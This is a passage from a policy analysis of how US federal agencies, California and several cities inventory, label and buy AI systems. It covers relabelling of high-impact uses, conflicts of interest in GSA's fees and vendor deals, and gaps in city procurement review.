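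Agencies had some excuse for being late. The government had shut down for 43 days the previous autumn, and Homeland Security was in a separate partial shutdown when the deadline passed. But Quinn Anex-Ries pointed out that the Biden administration had issued similar requirements in March 2024, which gave agencies about two years to prepare.

### Homeland Security and the Small Business Administration

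Homeland Security matters most here because of how its officers use AI. Its January 2026 inventory listed 51 active uses as high-impact, 108 as not high-impact, and 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One of the 51 was Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration agents use to photograph people and match their faces against government records. Agents had been using it since May 2025, but Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had still not finished the impact assessment or the monitoring plan, and had no fail-safe and no way for a misidentified person to appeal.

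The department posted its next inventory in late July, more than three months after the deadline. It had filled in most of the safeguard fields for its high-impact uses but emptied some. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased the safeguard information it had published in January. ICE moved its licence-plate tracking tool, which it said had been operational since September 2025, back to pilot status and deleted that tool's safeguard fields too. Those fields had all read "in-progress" in January, and ICE would have had to stop using the tool if it had kept it in the deployed category with that work unfinished. The department published reasons for only some of its changes and did not answer reporters' questions for FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

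Some of the July changes went the other way. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool called Answer Engine as high-impact and described its safeguards, although it marked appeals as not applicable. ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated from one to five how likely people awaiting immigration decisions were to abscond. It is unclear whether the safeguards influenced that decision.

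The Small Business Administration (SBA) published its first AI inventory in March 2026, although requirements for one had been developing since 2020. When GAO asked about the delay, officials could not explain it, citing missing records and staff turnover (GAO 2026). As of April, the SBA reported no high-impact uses of AI.

In late September, SBA's inspector general published an advisory that singled out a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic relief loans, which was missing from the inventory. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) connects the pilot with a $300,000 contract that the agency signed with Palantir in January. The inspector general thought the pilot met the definition of high-impact. SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent and OMB presumes that both fraud detection and loan decisions are high-impact. A certified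 pilot would have been exempt from the safeguards but would still have had to appear in the inventory. The inspector general had no power to change the label, but the agency accepted all six of the advisory's recommendations, including one for a better process to identify high-impact uses.

GAO had already found most agencies' early AI inventories incomplete or inaccurate. It separately recommended that Homeland Security add steps to verify its entries. The department agreed, and GAO lists the recommendation as open.

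### California's two surveys

California gives its IT office a similar job under a 2023 law, Assembly Bill 302. The Department of Technology must make a yearly inventory of "high-risk automated decision systems" across state agencies. The definition is broader than OMB's in that it covers systems that "assist or replace" human decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, so a fraud score that only helps a claims officer decide would count. The law covers most state departments and the California State University, but not the University of California, the legislature or the courts (California Code, 2024).

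The California Department of Technology's first report, *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), found no such systems in state government. This was hard to believe because the corrections department had for years used COMPAS, a program that scores how likely prisoners are to reoffend. The unemployment agency had used fraud-detection software that paused benefits for 600,000 people between Christmas and New Year in 2020. CalMatters (2025) also contrasted the finding with the legislature's estimates, made for a separate bill, that assessing the risks of such algorithms in state agencies would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

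The California Department of Technology gathers its data by asking state departments to submit lists, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. A commentary in CalMatters (2026) reports that its writers requested the records behind the first report and received one spreadsheet, with a column headed "Is ADS used" and a "no" for every agency. They found no sign that the technology department had inquired further.

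In June 2026, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) listed six high-risk systems in use. They include COMPAS and software that evaluates whether unemployment claims are fraudulent, as well as programs the state university uses to run exams remotely and detect AI-written assignments. The inventory also covers two systems not in use. One, still in development, would judge whether cannabis packaging appeals to children. The state university had dropped the other, a language model for reviewing job applications. Another six systems initially looked high-risk, but the state decided they were not. They include an AI tool the finance department uses to analyse bills.

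The law's definition had not changed, and California had been using some of the six for years. The department attributes the change to evaluating agencies' answers more thoroughly, meeting with them and asking about their systems, according to Johnson's *California Admits Using High-Risk AI*. So most of the rise from zero to six probably comes from the questioning, though systems that agencies adopted or altered in between could account for part of it.

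Six may still be too low. The report leaves out the state's generative AI pilots, including an assistant for state employees called Poppy, and the state university's contract for ChatGPT. These tools probably belong on the list if caseworkers use them to rank applicants, but probably not if people only use them to draft letters.

### Why the label is the weak step

OMB's memo requires its seven safeguards only if an agency judges an AI system to be high-impact. If the official at the benefits agency decides that the fraud tool is not high-impact, the memo does not require the agency to carry out an impact assessment, get an independent review or offer an appeal. The agency can also leave the safeguard fields blank, which withholds information from the public that might have exposed a bad decision. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology said of Homeland Security's revisions that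 "the file gets thinner" once the department decides a system is less risky.

Relabelling is also much less work than a waiver, which needs the Chief AI Officer's personal decision, a risk assessment, a report to OMB and a renewal every year. An agency facing a deadline will tend to relabel the use and explain why in writing. Consistent with this, agencies placed 110 uses in the category "presumed high-impact but determined not" in their 2025 inventories, while FedScoop found hardly any waivers. M-25-21 directs agencies to publish a summary of each determination and the reason for it, but the list of fields for the 2025 inventory has a multiple-choice question on whether a use is high-impact and no space for the reason. The reasons that agencies did publish were often short, running to about two sentences at Health and Human Services.

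Health and Human Services labelled two of its nearly 450 AI uses high-impact, compared with 59% of the uses at Veterans Affairs, 36% at Justice and 23% at Homeland Security. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* describes a planned tool that would read the essays of applicants for nursing scholarships and "do the first cut at scoring". The department did not even list this tool as presumed high-impact. A low first score could presumably end an applicant's chances before anyone read the essay closely.

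Most of these disputes are over the words "a principal basis". Agencies tend to argue that their tool only supports a human decision. That argument is weaker than they suggest, because OMB's text allows a high-impact label "whether there is or is not human oversight", and an output can be *a* principal basis alongside others.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, made the most careful version of the agencies' argument in August 2026. In a hiring memo, described in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), it advised that AI used to evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact. OPM reasoned that an official who independently reviews the supporting data, checks the logic and then adopts the AI's work has supplied a separate justification for the decision.

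This is sound as far as it goes, but it depends on what the official actually does. A manager who reads only the AI's summaries has no independent basis for choosing, yet would sign the same form as one who read ten applications before looking at the AI's ranking. Training and monitoring could show which is happening, but OPM's reading removes the duty to provide them. Staff time is also a problem. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) reported that view from an IT official at the Agriculture Department. If officials there are too few to review what the AI produces, an exemption that assumes careful review will fail in the offices that rely on it most.

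This doesn't prove that agencies are relabelling in bad faith. Friedler thinks the phrase confuses some officials and gives others a loophole. AI usually informs a person's decision, she said, and it "can be really hard to tell" how much it affected the result. She would ask only whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. California's "assist or replace" wording comes close to that test, but the state still reported zero in the first year, so a clearer definition would help only if somebody also questioned the agencies' answers.

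Some relabelling is surely correct. Copilot is a general office assistant, and the Energy Department may have been overcautious when it first called it high-impact. OPM's chief information officer said agencies had been defaulting to the high-impact standard for any use of AI in hiring. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories, and 85% of those that agencies had flagged as risky under the Biden rules kept an equivalent label under Trump's. Agencies downgraded 32, nine of them law enforcement tools at the Justice Department, and upgraded eight. Downgrading therefore looks limited, although Brookings could not match every entry, and the 32 include tools that triage threats for FBI field offices.

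Two entries from Health and Human Services show how little an outsider can determine from the inventory. In 2024 the department listed an AI tool that would extract data from reports about the safety of migrant children released from its care and recommend which reports staff should handle first. A very similar 2025 entry describes extracting data and checking that forms are complete, but doesn't mention priorities. If the department dropped the ranking, the lower label is reasonable. If it only removed the ranking from the description, a score could still delay a child's case, without any of the safeguards.

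### What an outside check would need to see

An outside checker would first have to compare the inventory with other records to find what is missing. SBA's fraud pilot appeared in federal contracting documents in January but not in the inventory the agency posted in March. Contract records will not include tools that staff built themselves, so the checker would also need lists of the software each agency has authorised to run on its network.

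For each use, the checker needs the written determination and a view of the screen that staff work from, because a tool that displays an address is different from one that also displays a score. Inventory entries are little help. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* found that their descriptions are typically one sentence long.

The hardest thing to establish is how much the AI influences the result, but the checker can measure it. Suppose the benefits agency's tool flags 1,000 claims in a month and staff hold back 980 of them. The tool may be very accurate, or staff may hold back whatever it flags. To find out, the agency could give experienced staff a sample of the same claims with the tool's score hidden and compare their decisions. If they would have held back only 600 of the 1,000 without the score, then the score is a principal basis for stopping payments,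 even if the official determined otherwise. The test takes some staff time, but the agency could run it on a few hundred claims.

The checker also needs to see what has changed over time. FedScoop spotted the deleted fields at Homeland Security because its reporters could compare the July file with January's. Each use is supposed to have a permanent identifier so that people can track it through name changes, but some agencies do not maintain these identifiers, and OMB lets agencies remove the identifier column from the public version. Keeping the column and recording the date and reason for every change of label or status would take agencies almost no work.

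Finally, the checker needs to see the uses an agency cleared as well as the ones it flagged, because wrongly clearing a system is more dangerous than wrongly flagging one. California's second report discloses that the state considered six more systems and decided they were not high-risk, so a legislator who doubts the decision on the finance department's bill-analysis tool knows which department to ask.

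## Conflicts of interest in the double role

The officials who classify AI systems by risk often have a second role that gives them a reason to want those systems used. They may have bought the system or may run it, or their office may earn money when agencies buy more. The term "conflict of interest" covers this situation as well as private corruption and contractors with divided loyalties, but the remedies differ.

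### Three problems with one name

An official has a private interest in a decision that could enrich the official, a relative or a future employer. Federal law makes it a crime for executive branch employees to work on matters that affect their own finances, unless they have a waiver. In the best-known purchasing case, Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force procurement official, admitted in court in 2004 that she had favoured Boeing in negotiations after the company hired members of her family.

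AI can make this sort of favouritism easier to hide. Suppose an evaluator at the benefits agency prefers one vendor's fraud tool for private reasons. The evaluator can write a requirement that only that vendor's model meets, such as a particular way of scoring claims, and few colleagues will know enough to object. If the contract gives the agency no right to test the tool or inspect its records, nobody can later show that a losing bidder had a better one. Rushing makes favouritism even easier to hide because fewer people review each purchase. The testing rights in GSA's clause therefore offer some protection against corruption as well as bad software.

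The public record on AI policy mostly shows arrangements that create a risk of private gain. David Sacks, the White House AI and crypto "czar" until March 2026, worked part time because he kept his role at the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*. He left after using up his permitted 130 days. He advised on policy, and GovCIO does not report that he steered any purchase. The same roster includes a Pentagon AI chief who came from Amazon Web Services and a former AI chief at the Food and Drug Administration who had spent 14 years at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. Such hires bring knowledge that government offices need, and the usual precaution is to keep them away from their old employers' contracts for a time.

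A contractor has a different problem when it owes duties to two parties, which purchasing lawyers call an organisational conflict of interest. A consultancy that helps the benefits agency write its requirements for a fraud tool should not then bid to supply it, and a vendor should not evaluate its rivals. ProPublica's reporters found an example in cloud computing, where the government relies on "independent" assessors to verify providers' security claims, but the providers pay the assessors (Dudley, 2026, *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*). An assessor known for giving failing assessments would presumably attract fewer clients.

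An office that both buys AI and sets AI policy has lawful duties that conflict, even if every official involved is honest. The Chief AI Officer at the benefits agency gains nothing personally if the fraud tool stays on, but has orders to expand the agency's use of AI, and switching the tool off would count against that goal. Recusal, the standard remedy for private interests, does not help because any replacement would have the same orders. To resolve the conflict, the government would have to separate the two jobs or let an outsider check the work.

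Conflicts of interest in the double role come mainly from the duty to promote AI, fee income, deals with vendors, and the supply of tools. The vendor deals are the only source with a documented case where they seem to have shaped a purchasing decision. The other conflicts are built into how the offices are set up, and nobody has yet shown that they changed a particular decision.

### Promoting AI and restraining it

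The White House wants Chief AI Officers to act as "AI advocates", and OMB tells agencies to appoint someone to "champion" their AI goals. The same person oversees compliance with OMB's rule that agencies must stop using a high-impact system if they can't properly reduce its risks.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* appears to resolve the tension by having the officers promote lower-risk AI and reduce the risks of higher-impact AI. This would work if someone else decided which systems belonged in which group. But the Chief AI Officer can overrule any risk label, so the same person decides whether to promote or restrain the fraud tool.

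Many of these officers also run their agency's technology or data office. GovCIO's roster, updated on October 19, 2026, names 18 people who lead AI at federal agencies. Four of them are also their agency's chief information officer, and another four lead its data office. At the Federal Trade Commission, one official holds all three posts. GovCIO could not identify a current AI chief at six agencies, including Justice and Homeland Security. In 2025, FedScoop's *Here are the agency officials leading AI deployment under Trump* identified 17 AI chiefs, including five chief information officers and five data leaders. The two lists cover different sets of agencies, so the drop from ten to eight does not show that agencies are separating the jobs.

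A chief information officer is responsible for delivering systems and keeping them running. If a benefits agency's chief information officer bought its fraud tool last year and is now also its Chief AI Officer, pausing the tool means admitting that the purchase went wrong.

There is a serious case for combining the posts. Taka Ariga, who was at once chief AI officer, chief data officer and director of enterprise data and AI at the Office of Personnel Management, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Why Federal Tech Leaders Are Wearing Many Hats* that the overlap can speed up decisions and clarify who is accountable. Nick Hart, who heads the Data Foundation, a research group, argued that adoption decisions should involve someone who understands the quality of the data. For example, an officer who knew that a quarter of the agency's address records were out of date would distrust a fraud score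 based on addresses, while a separate risk officer with no technical staff might never learn that the records were unreliable.

Ariga also found that "while responsibilities multiplied, time did not". The Data Foundation and Deloitte surveyed federal data officials, and 30% of the chief data officers who replied also held the AI post. Only 12% of the 189 people contacted responded, so that is seven people at most. Hart said the respondents were coping by cutting back on work with the private sector and the public. If that is typical, busy officers are dropping conversations where they might hear claimants' complaints.

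The evidence does not show that the duty to promote AI caused agencies to relabel high-impact uses as they did before the April 2026 deadline. An unclear definition, excessive caution in the first round of labels, and the deadline itself could each have produced the same pattern. A Chief AI Officer's second job also does not predict how an agency will label its systems. In 2025 the Chief AI Officer at Health and Human Services was also its chief information officer, and his counterpart at Veterans Affairs was also its chief technology officer. Health and Human Services gave the high-impact label to almost none of its AI uses, while Veterans Affairs gave it to more than half.

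To show that the duty changed a decision, an investigator would need something like an email showing that an officer kept a flawed tool running to meet an adoption goal. OMB could make such evidence easier to find by asking agencies how many systems each officer has paused or rejected because of risk. It already asks them to assess how mature their AI adoption is and to publish strategies for removing barriers to it.

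Australia has acknowledged the tension more openly. Its government gives agencies both an accountable official, who answers for following the AI policy, and a chief AI officer. Where one person takes both jobs, official guidance recommends that the agency explain in writing how it will manage "the potential tensions", according to iTnews' *Federal chief AI officer roles set to go to existing APS staffers*. Two agencies, the federal police and the corporate regulator, planned to combine the posts, and 16 others did not respond to iTnews. An auditor could at least compare the written explanation with what the officer did, though writing it down will not remove the conflict.

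### A percentage of every sale

GSA charges an Industrial Funding Fee to help cover the cost of running its standing contracts, so it does not rely only on Congress for that money. The fee is currently 0.75% of sales unless a solicitation sets another rate, according to GSA's *MAS and VA FSS Industrial Funding Fee (IFF) Rates*. The ordering agencies bear the cost. If the fee brings in more than the programme costs, GSA can spend the surplus on its other authorised programmes.

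Some state offices work the same way. Texas's technology department, the Department of Information Resources (DIR), chooses vendors for its IT contracts, negotiates the discounts, monitors whether vendors comply, and reviews their sales reports to confirm that it has received its fee, according to the state legislature's budget staff (Legislative Budget Board, 2015). Older DIR contracts quoted in *DIR Administrative Fee*, from Law Insider, an online library of contract language, set the fee at 0.75% of all sales after returns. In *Administrative Fees on State Contracts*, from NASPO, the national association of state purchasing offices, one state reports a rate of 1.25%, another 1%, and some charge nothing.

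| Contracts | Fee | Office's income on $100 million of sales |
|---|---|---|
| GSA Schedule | 0.75% | $750,000 |
| Veterans Affairs schedules for drugs and medical equipment | 0.5% | $500,000 |
| Veterans Affairs schedule for health care staffing | 1% | $1 million |
| Texas DIR, older contracts | 0.75% | $750,000 |
| A state charging 1.25% | 1.25% | $1.25 million |

The office earns more when agencies buy more, however well the products work. If a strict AI clause drove away a vendor with $20 million a year in Schedule sales, GSA would lose $150,000 a year in fees. Palantir and others warned GSA that the draft clause might push companies to sell elsewhere, which would also reduce GSA's own income.

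GSA softened the clause, but nothing in the public record links the changes to fees, and groups that pay no fees had asked for some of the changes. GSA also kept its testing rights and the override of vendors' own terms, which an office that cared mainly about fees would probably have given up.

The fee also does not explain GSA's recent discounts. When GSA negotiates half price for an AI product, it halves its fee on each unit, so its income rises only if agencies more than double their use. On a $1 offer, the fee is less than a cent.

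Some regulators also depend on industry fees, a precedent that defenders of fee funding can cite. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA a fee when they apply to market a new drug, and such fees now fund well over half of its drug review. But a company owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. GSA has a more direct incentive to say yes because it receives its money only if a sale goes through.

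The contrast is imperfect, because the FDA also collects annual fees for drugs already on the market, so approvals bring it some later income. It also negotiates its review deadlines with the industry each time Congress renews the fee law, and critics can fairly say that it has grown dependent on the companies it judges. The more important difference is that the FDA must refuse a drug unless the maker shows that it is safe and effective. GSA must find that a vendor is responsible and its price fair, but no comparable statute requires it to find that a fraud tool treats honest claimants correctly before it lets agencies order one. An office can therefore take industry fees and still regulate, provided it has a legal test to apply that the fees do not alter.

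A purchasing office could weaken the incentive without giving up fee income. NASPO lists flat transaction fees, training charges and membership fees among the alternatives to a percentage fee. If GSA charged the same amount for a $10,000 order as for a $10 million one, it would have less reason to worry about losing its biggest vendors. Small agencies placing small orders would pay proportionately more, which is probably the main argument against a flat fee.

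### Setting the terms while making the deals

Under its OneGov programme, GSA negotiates prices with technology companies for the whole government. In 2025 it announced AI offers at nominal prices, including Anthropic's Claude for $1 and Google's Gemini for 47 cents per agency. These offers were due to expire in 2026, and GSA spent the summer looking for replacements. Its director of IT products, Birgit Smeltzer, said in August that staff were working "very closely" with manufacturers on extensions and new offers (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*).

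In August, GSA was also between the second draft of its AI clause and the final text. It announced a new deal with OpenAI on September 10, about three weeks before it published the clause, and one with Anthropic on October 27, eight days after the clause became mandatory. GSA was seeking discounts from the AI companies while deciding which obligations to impose on them.

Under the OpenAI deal, agencies get half off ChatGPT usage until the end of 2028, with no minimum order. They now pay for the tokens (small chunks of text) they use instead of a nominal fee for access (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Anthropic's deal replaces the $1 offer with 40% off Claude on similar terms, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026).

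Pricing by use makes it more profitable for the vendor to promote its product. OpenAI now earns more when a federal employee asks ChatGPT another question, which it did not under a $1 offer. *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a summary of GSA's documents by the technology blog Bot Mutiny, reports that the new agreement also includes an OpenAI Academy to train government staff and help them deploy the product. The training may well be useful, but it comes from a company that is paid more when the trainees use more. Analysts at the research firms Gartner and Forrester have also warned that pricing by use makes costs hard to predict, and that a few heavy users can account for much of the bill.

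GSA has its own reason to want a high savings figure. News reports in August put the savings from all OneGov deals, including those for other kinds of technology, at more than $1.6 billion (Robles 2026, *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B*). The actual saving depends on what agencies would have paid without the deals. If an agency spends $1 million on half-price tokens, GSA could count a saving of $1 million against the list price, even if the agency would have bought nothing at full price. Under the new agreement, OpenAI supplies GSA with the data on use and cost savings. Both OpenAI and GSA look better if the reported savings are large, so an independent auditor should check them before anyone uses them to judge the deal at its one-year checkpoint.

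GSA also advises the buyers. In April 2025, OMB told GSA to plan public guides on buying AI and to build an online library of purchasing resources, which could include standard clauses and negotiated prices (MeriTalk). A contracting officer at the benefits agency who is deciding whether to order through a OneGov deal may consult guidance from the office that negotiated the deal.

The best argument for keeping the buying and policy jobs together is bargaining power. The benefits agency alone could not have persuaded OpenAI to cut its prices in half, and it would have struggled to get testing rights or advance notice of model changes. GSA lists both the discount and its AI terms as parts of the OpenAI deal. A company that wants access to the whole government has a reason to accept both. An office that only wrote rules could ask for the same protections but would have no sale to offer in return.

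The clearest harm so far was at one of GSA's customers, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). HHS gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025, after Anthropic had offered it to agencies for $1. On October 19, 2026, less than two weeks before the offer expired, HHS announced that it planned to pay Anthropic for continued service without a competition. It argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting, summarising and data analysis, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026).

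Those needs are ordinary, and several companies' chatbots could meet them. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law professor who proposed changes to GSA's clause, read the notice as an admission that the department had become dependent on Claude. She said that wanting to avoid the trouble of switching was "not a normal justification" for skipping a competition. Earlier in 2026 the FDA, one of the department's agencies, began moving its chatbot Elsa from Claude to Google's Gemini after the administration banned Anthropic during the company's dispute with the Pentagon. The move weakens the department's case because it shows that staff could change models when they had to, though switching one chatbot is a smaller job than switching a tool for the entire workforce.

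A promotional price seems to have shaped a later decision at the Department of Health and Human Services. The department adopted Claude widely when it cost almost nothing, then cited that deployment as the reason not to consider other vendors. In April 2025, OMB had told agencies both to adopt AI faster and to avoid dependence on one vendor, and the department appears to have put speed first. But it described the award as a stopgap before a competition among several vendors, and it did not answer FedScoop's questions, so its full reasoning remains unknown. The case shows GSA's discount helping to produce the dependence that GSA's rules are supposed to prevent, but it does not show that GSA relaxed any rule for Anthropic.

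Dudley thinks officials should have foreseen the problem with the 2025 AI deals from their experience with Microsoft. After a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s, the company offered the government a "free" security upgrade and $150 million in technical services. She concludes that such gifts are never free. A simple precaution would be to require agencies to estimate the cost of leaving a product before they accept a promotional price, and to run the competition months before the discount ends.

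### When the rule-writer supplies the tool

GSA also provides AI itself. In August 2025 it launched USAi, a platform where federal employees could try several companies' models at no charge. Since September 2026 agencies have had to pay a platform fee plus the cost of what they use. GSA did not give reporters the amount.

Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, has made the case to agencies for a shared platform. GSA handles the purchasing and testing, which he called the "boring" work, so an agency can avoid months of trials and security approvals (FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026)). He argued that agencies would otherwise run separate pilots and solve the same problems repeatedly, as they did during the slow move to cloud computing. He is probably right that a shared platform saves effort, because if twenty agencies each spent six months testing the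 same model, the government would pay for the same work twenty times.

However, the savings depend on agencies trusting GSA's tests, and GSA now earns a fee when they do. Enforcement creates a second problem, because GSA's AI clause lets the government suspend an LLM at any time. If a model on USAi started giving unreliable answers, GSA would have to consider interrupting a service it sells to other agencies, a milder version of the problem any vendor has with recalling its own product. Offering several models reduces the problem because GSA can remove one and leave the others running, but a fault in the platform itself would affect all of them.

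The overlap has reached the top of the government's IT offices. Greg Barbaccia, who was due to leave OMB at the end of August 2026, was the federal chief information officer, the acting director of GSA's in-house technology arm, the Technology Transformation Services, and a senior adviser to GSA's head. He therefore worked both for OMB, the budget office that checks agencies' AI reports, and for GSA, which submits them. GSA's inventory did not sort its AI uses by risk. Nothing suggests that his posts caused the omission, but OMB would have found it awkward to press GSA to correct it.

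California's equivalent is Poppy, an AI assistant for state employees that runs on models including Claude. They can use it to draft documents, research policy and build custom AI tools. According to a state website, 67 departments gave input during the pilot, and the state planned to begin a full rollout in July 2026 (Johnson). The governor's office supports the project, and the governor also oversees the technology department, which left Poppy out of its June report on high-risk systems.

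Whether Poppy belonged there depends on how people use it. To count as high-risk, a system must assist or replace a significant human decision and produce a simplified output, such as a score, a classification or a recommendation. Routine drafting does neither, so Poppy probably falls outside the definition when used as a general assistant.

If a department uses Poppy to build a tool that ranks applicants, such as one that sorts benefit applications by likely fraud, the state should list that tool. But the department's staff might never think of it as a separate system, and a yearly survey of software products will tend to miss it. The technology department could ask departments what they have built with Poppy, and log files might already contain that information.

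The omission looks more like a narrow reading of the law than a favour to the governor, since the department also left out the state university's ChatGPT contract, which is not his project. But the department could have listed Poppy among the systems it had considered and cleared. Senate Bill 1248 would have barred state employees from basing a decision solely on an automated system, however the system was labelled, but it died in the appropriations process in May.

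### Does the buyer suffer when the tool fails?

Defenders of the double role answer all these worries by arguing that a buyer who writes weak rules has to use the bad software that results, while a vendor or a distant regulator does not. This is a strong argument about some kinds of failure. If the benefits agency's chatbot crashes every afternoon, or the vendor loses the agency's data, the agency's own staff have to deal with the problem and will want better terms next time. GSA's requirement for side-by-side access to old and new models addresses a nuisance familiar to people who run software.

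The argument is much weaker when an error harms someone else. Suppose the benefits agency's fraud tool leads staff to hold back 380 claims in one month that they would otherwise have paid. If those claims average $800 and are all honest, the agency has wrongly withheld $304,000. Some claimants will appeal and get their money. If half give up, the agency keeps $152,000, which will look like prevented fraud in its accounts unless somebody checks the held claims.

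Even a public failure may not change how an office reports on its systems. California's unemployment agency surely suffered for the mass pause in benefits in 2020, but its fraud software was still missing from the state's first survey of high-risk systems.

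## What buyers know about AI, and which purchases they review

An office can only inventory the AI it knows about. Offices miss some AI because an employee paid for it with a card, a company gave it away, or a vendor added it to a program the office already used. Even when a purchase reaches a reviewer, that person may not know what to ask the vendor or how to judge the answer.

### Purchases that skip review

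In 2018 the public learned that police in New Orleans had been using predictive software from Palantir to decide where to send officers. Johnson and colleagues explain that because Palantir had donated the software, the deal did not trigger the city's usual checks, such as debate and approval by the city council. Council members did not know the partnership existed.

That case and several others prompted the research that Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) published in full as *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. Between December 2023 and June 2024 they interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities, 16 of whom worked in IT or innovation departments, and recorded 23 hours of audio. The researchers asked each person to walk through an AI purchase in their city, then describe what made such purchases hard. They sorted the transcripts into themes and checked what interviewees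 said about spending limits against the cities' purchasing handbooks.

The sample leans toward large cities because the researchers began with people they knew in four cities, who introduced them to contacts in three more. Ten of the 19 interviewees worked for cities of more than 500,000 people, and only three for cities of under 200,000. Small cities without contacts in university AI research are probably worse prepared than these seven, so the study is more likely to understate the problem than exaggerate it. The researchers did not interview vendors, so the stories of uncooperative companies come only from city employees.

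All seven cities used AI, and five had no capacity to build their own. Which purchases they reviewed depended heavily on price. A city sets a cost threshold, a dollar amount below which employees can buy without inviting bids, often with a government purchasing card. A purchasing director whom the study calls Olivia said that thresholds exist to "triage risk, by defining the [riskiest projects] based on dollar value". Sorting purchases by price works tolerably for furniture and road repairs but badly for AI, because a free program can take in the same benefit records as one that costs a million dollars.

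One chief information officer was pleased with a generative AI pilot that had cost his city $5. He knew about the pilot, but its price was too low to have brought it to anyone else's attention. In another city, an employee used a free transcription tool that collected data without proper consent. The vendor could have used residents' details and confidential city business to improve its models. "Adrian", an IT director there, said his department often could not see purchases below a five-figure limit until after colleagues had made them.

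A purchase below the threshold also skips negotiation. The employee accepts the vendor's standard terms, so any AI clause the city's lawyers have drafted is left out. Much the same happens when a city adopts a contract that another government has negotiated.

Some of the seven cities had closed these gaps. "Mari" described a city that sends anything involving a company through central review, including donations. In "Jennifer's" city, every employee must open a ticket with the IT office before buying new software. Three cities had set up an AI review separate from purchasing, so they can examine free tools as well as expensive ones. To save time on small purchases such as $20 subscriptions, reviewers sort requests by risk. One told the researchers that if your request is low-risk, you will "be on your way tomorrow".

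Johnson and colleagues conclude that governments acquire most AI outside formal competition. They may well be right, but interviews in seven cities cannot establish what share of AI governments acquire this way, and nobody counted the purchases. Counting them would be difficult, since one interviewee believed that their city had never bought anything involving AI, while colleagues said that it had.

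### Knowledge, leverage and the work after the sale

When AI did come up for review, the employees said that vendors knew more than they did, that they had little power to make vendors cooperate, and that nobody had decided who should check the system once it was running.

"I don't really know what the risks are to working with AI," one purchasing specialist said. Staff in another city bought a chatbot service without considering that it might give residents false information. That risk was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor, and vendors often did not volunteer information about it. Ordinary software reviews did not help much because they cover security, ease of use and fit with existing systems, and reviewers usually assume that the program works as intended.

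Jennifer's department asked vendors for statistics such as R-squared, which measures how closely a model's predictions track real outcomes, but still had trouble judging the answers. "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" she asked. The guidance available to cities lets each city set its own acceptable error rates, so a privacy specialist has to decide alone whether an R-squared of 0.6 is good enough for the job.

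Vendors often refused to answer questions, usually citing intellectual property. Employees reported getting no answer when they asked whether a company would train its models on city data or how accurate a system was for different demographic groups. One city that could not reach its vendor discovered that its contract allowed five support calls. Some companies were much more open. A drone vendor disclosed where its autonomous system performed poorly, and the city wrote its usage policy to keep the drones out of those places.

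A city's power over a vendor depended partly on whether its reviewers could block a purchase. "Rebecca" worked in a city whose council required AI review before purchase. When a vendor told her that basic performance information was proprietary, she stopped the purchase. In other cities the reviewers could only advise, and purchases went ahead even though the vendors had failed to meet the city's standards. Giving reviewers a veto requires no extra technical staff, so it is one of the cheaper reforms.

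Evaluating a system after the sale is harder to arrange. "Hana's" department wanted to know whether its gunshot detection system was still effective, but the vendor supplied no evaluations or advice on how to do one, so the staff devised their own measures. Devising them is difficult even for specialists. If officers find no shell casings after an alert, the system may have mistaken a firework for a gun, or the officers may have looked in the wrong place. Shots the system missed produce no alert to check.

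Four interviewees described evaluating models themselves, and all four worked for large cities. Seven thought the vendor should do the monitoring and auditing. A company has little reason to look for results that might end its contract, though a small IT office would understandably want to leave the work to the vendor. A city with no analysts could divide the work by requiring the vendor to hand over the system's records and paying a university or another outside evaluator to study them.

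### What the contracts contain

A contract is the main chance to require those records in advance. Kim and Kesari (2026), writing for the Federation of American Scientists in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, examined how often states use contracts this way. They divided 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah into 3,771 provisions and categorized each one.

| Category | Share of provisions | Approximate number | Examples |
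|---|---|---|---|
| Standard boilerplate | 77% | 2,900 | Excuses for disasters; indemnification, meaning who pays if someone sues |
| Transparency | 5.3% | 200 | Audit rights, reporting duties |
| Cybersecurity | 3.0% | 113 | Encryption, notice of breaches |
| Fairness and accountability | 2.4% | 90 | Non-discrimination, bias testing |

The remaining 12% or so falls outside the four published categories. Kim and Kesari describe the work as ongoing and explain their method in one sentence, which doesn't say whether people or software sorted the provisions, or how often two readers would have agreed. The article opens by referring to thousands of contracts, but the percentages come from the 215.

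A share of provisions is also a poor measure of protection. The average contract in the set has between 17 and 18 provisions, so one audit clause makes up nearly 6% of it. The 5.3% figure could mean that nearly every contract has one transparency provision, or that 40 contracts have five each and the rest have none. One strong audit clause may be all an agency needs, and adding 20 routine clauses to the contract would lower its transparency share without weakening that audit right.

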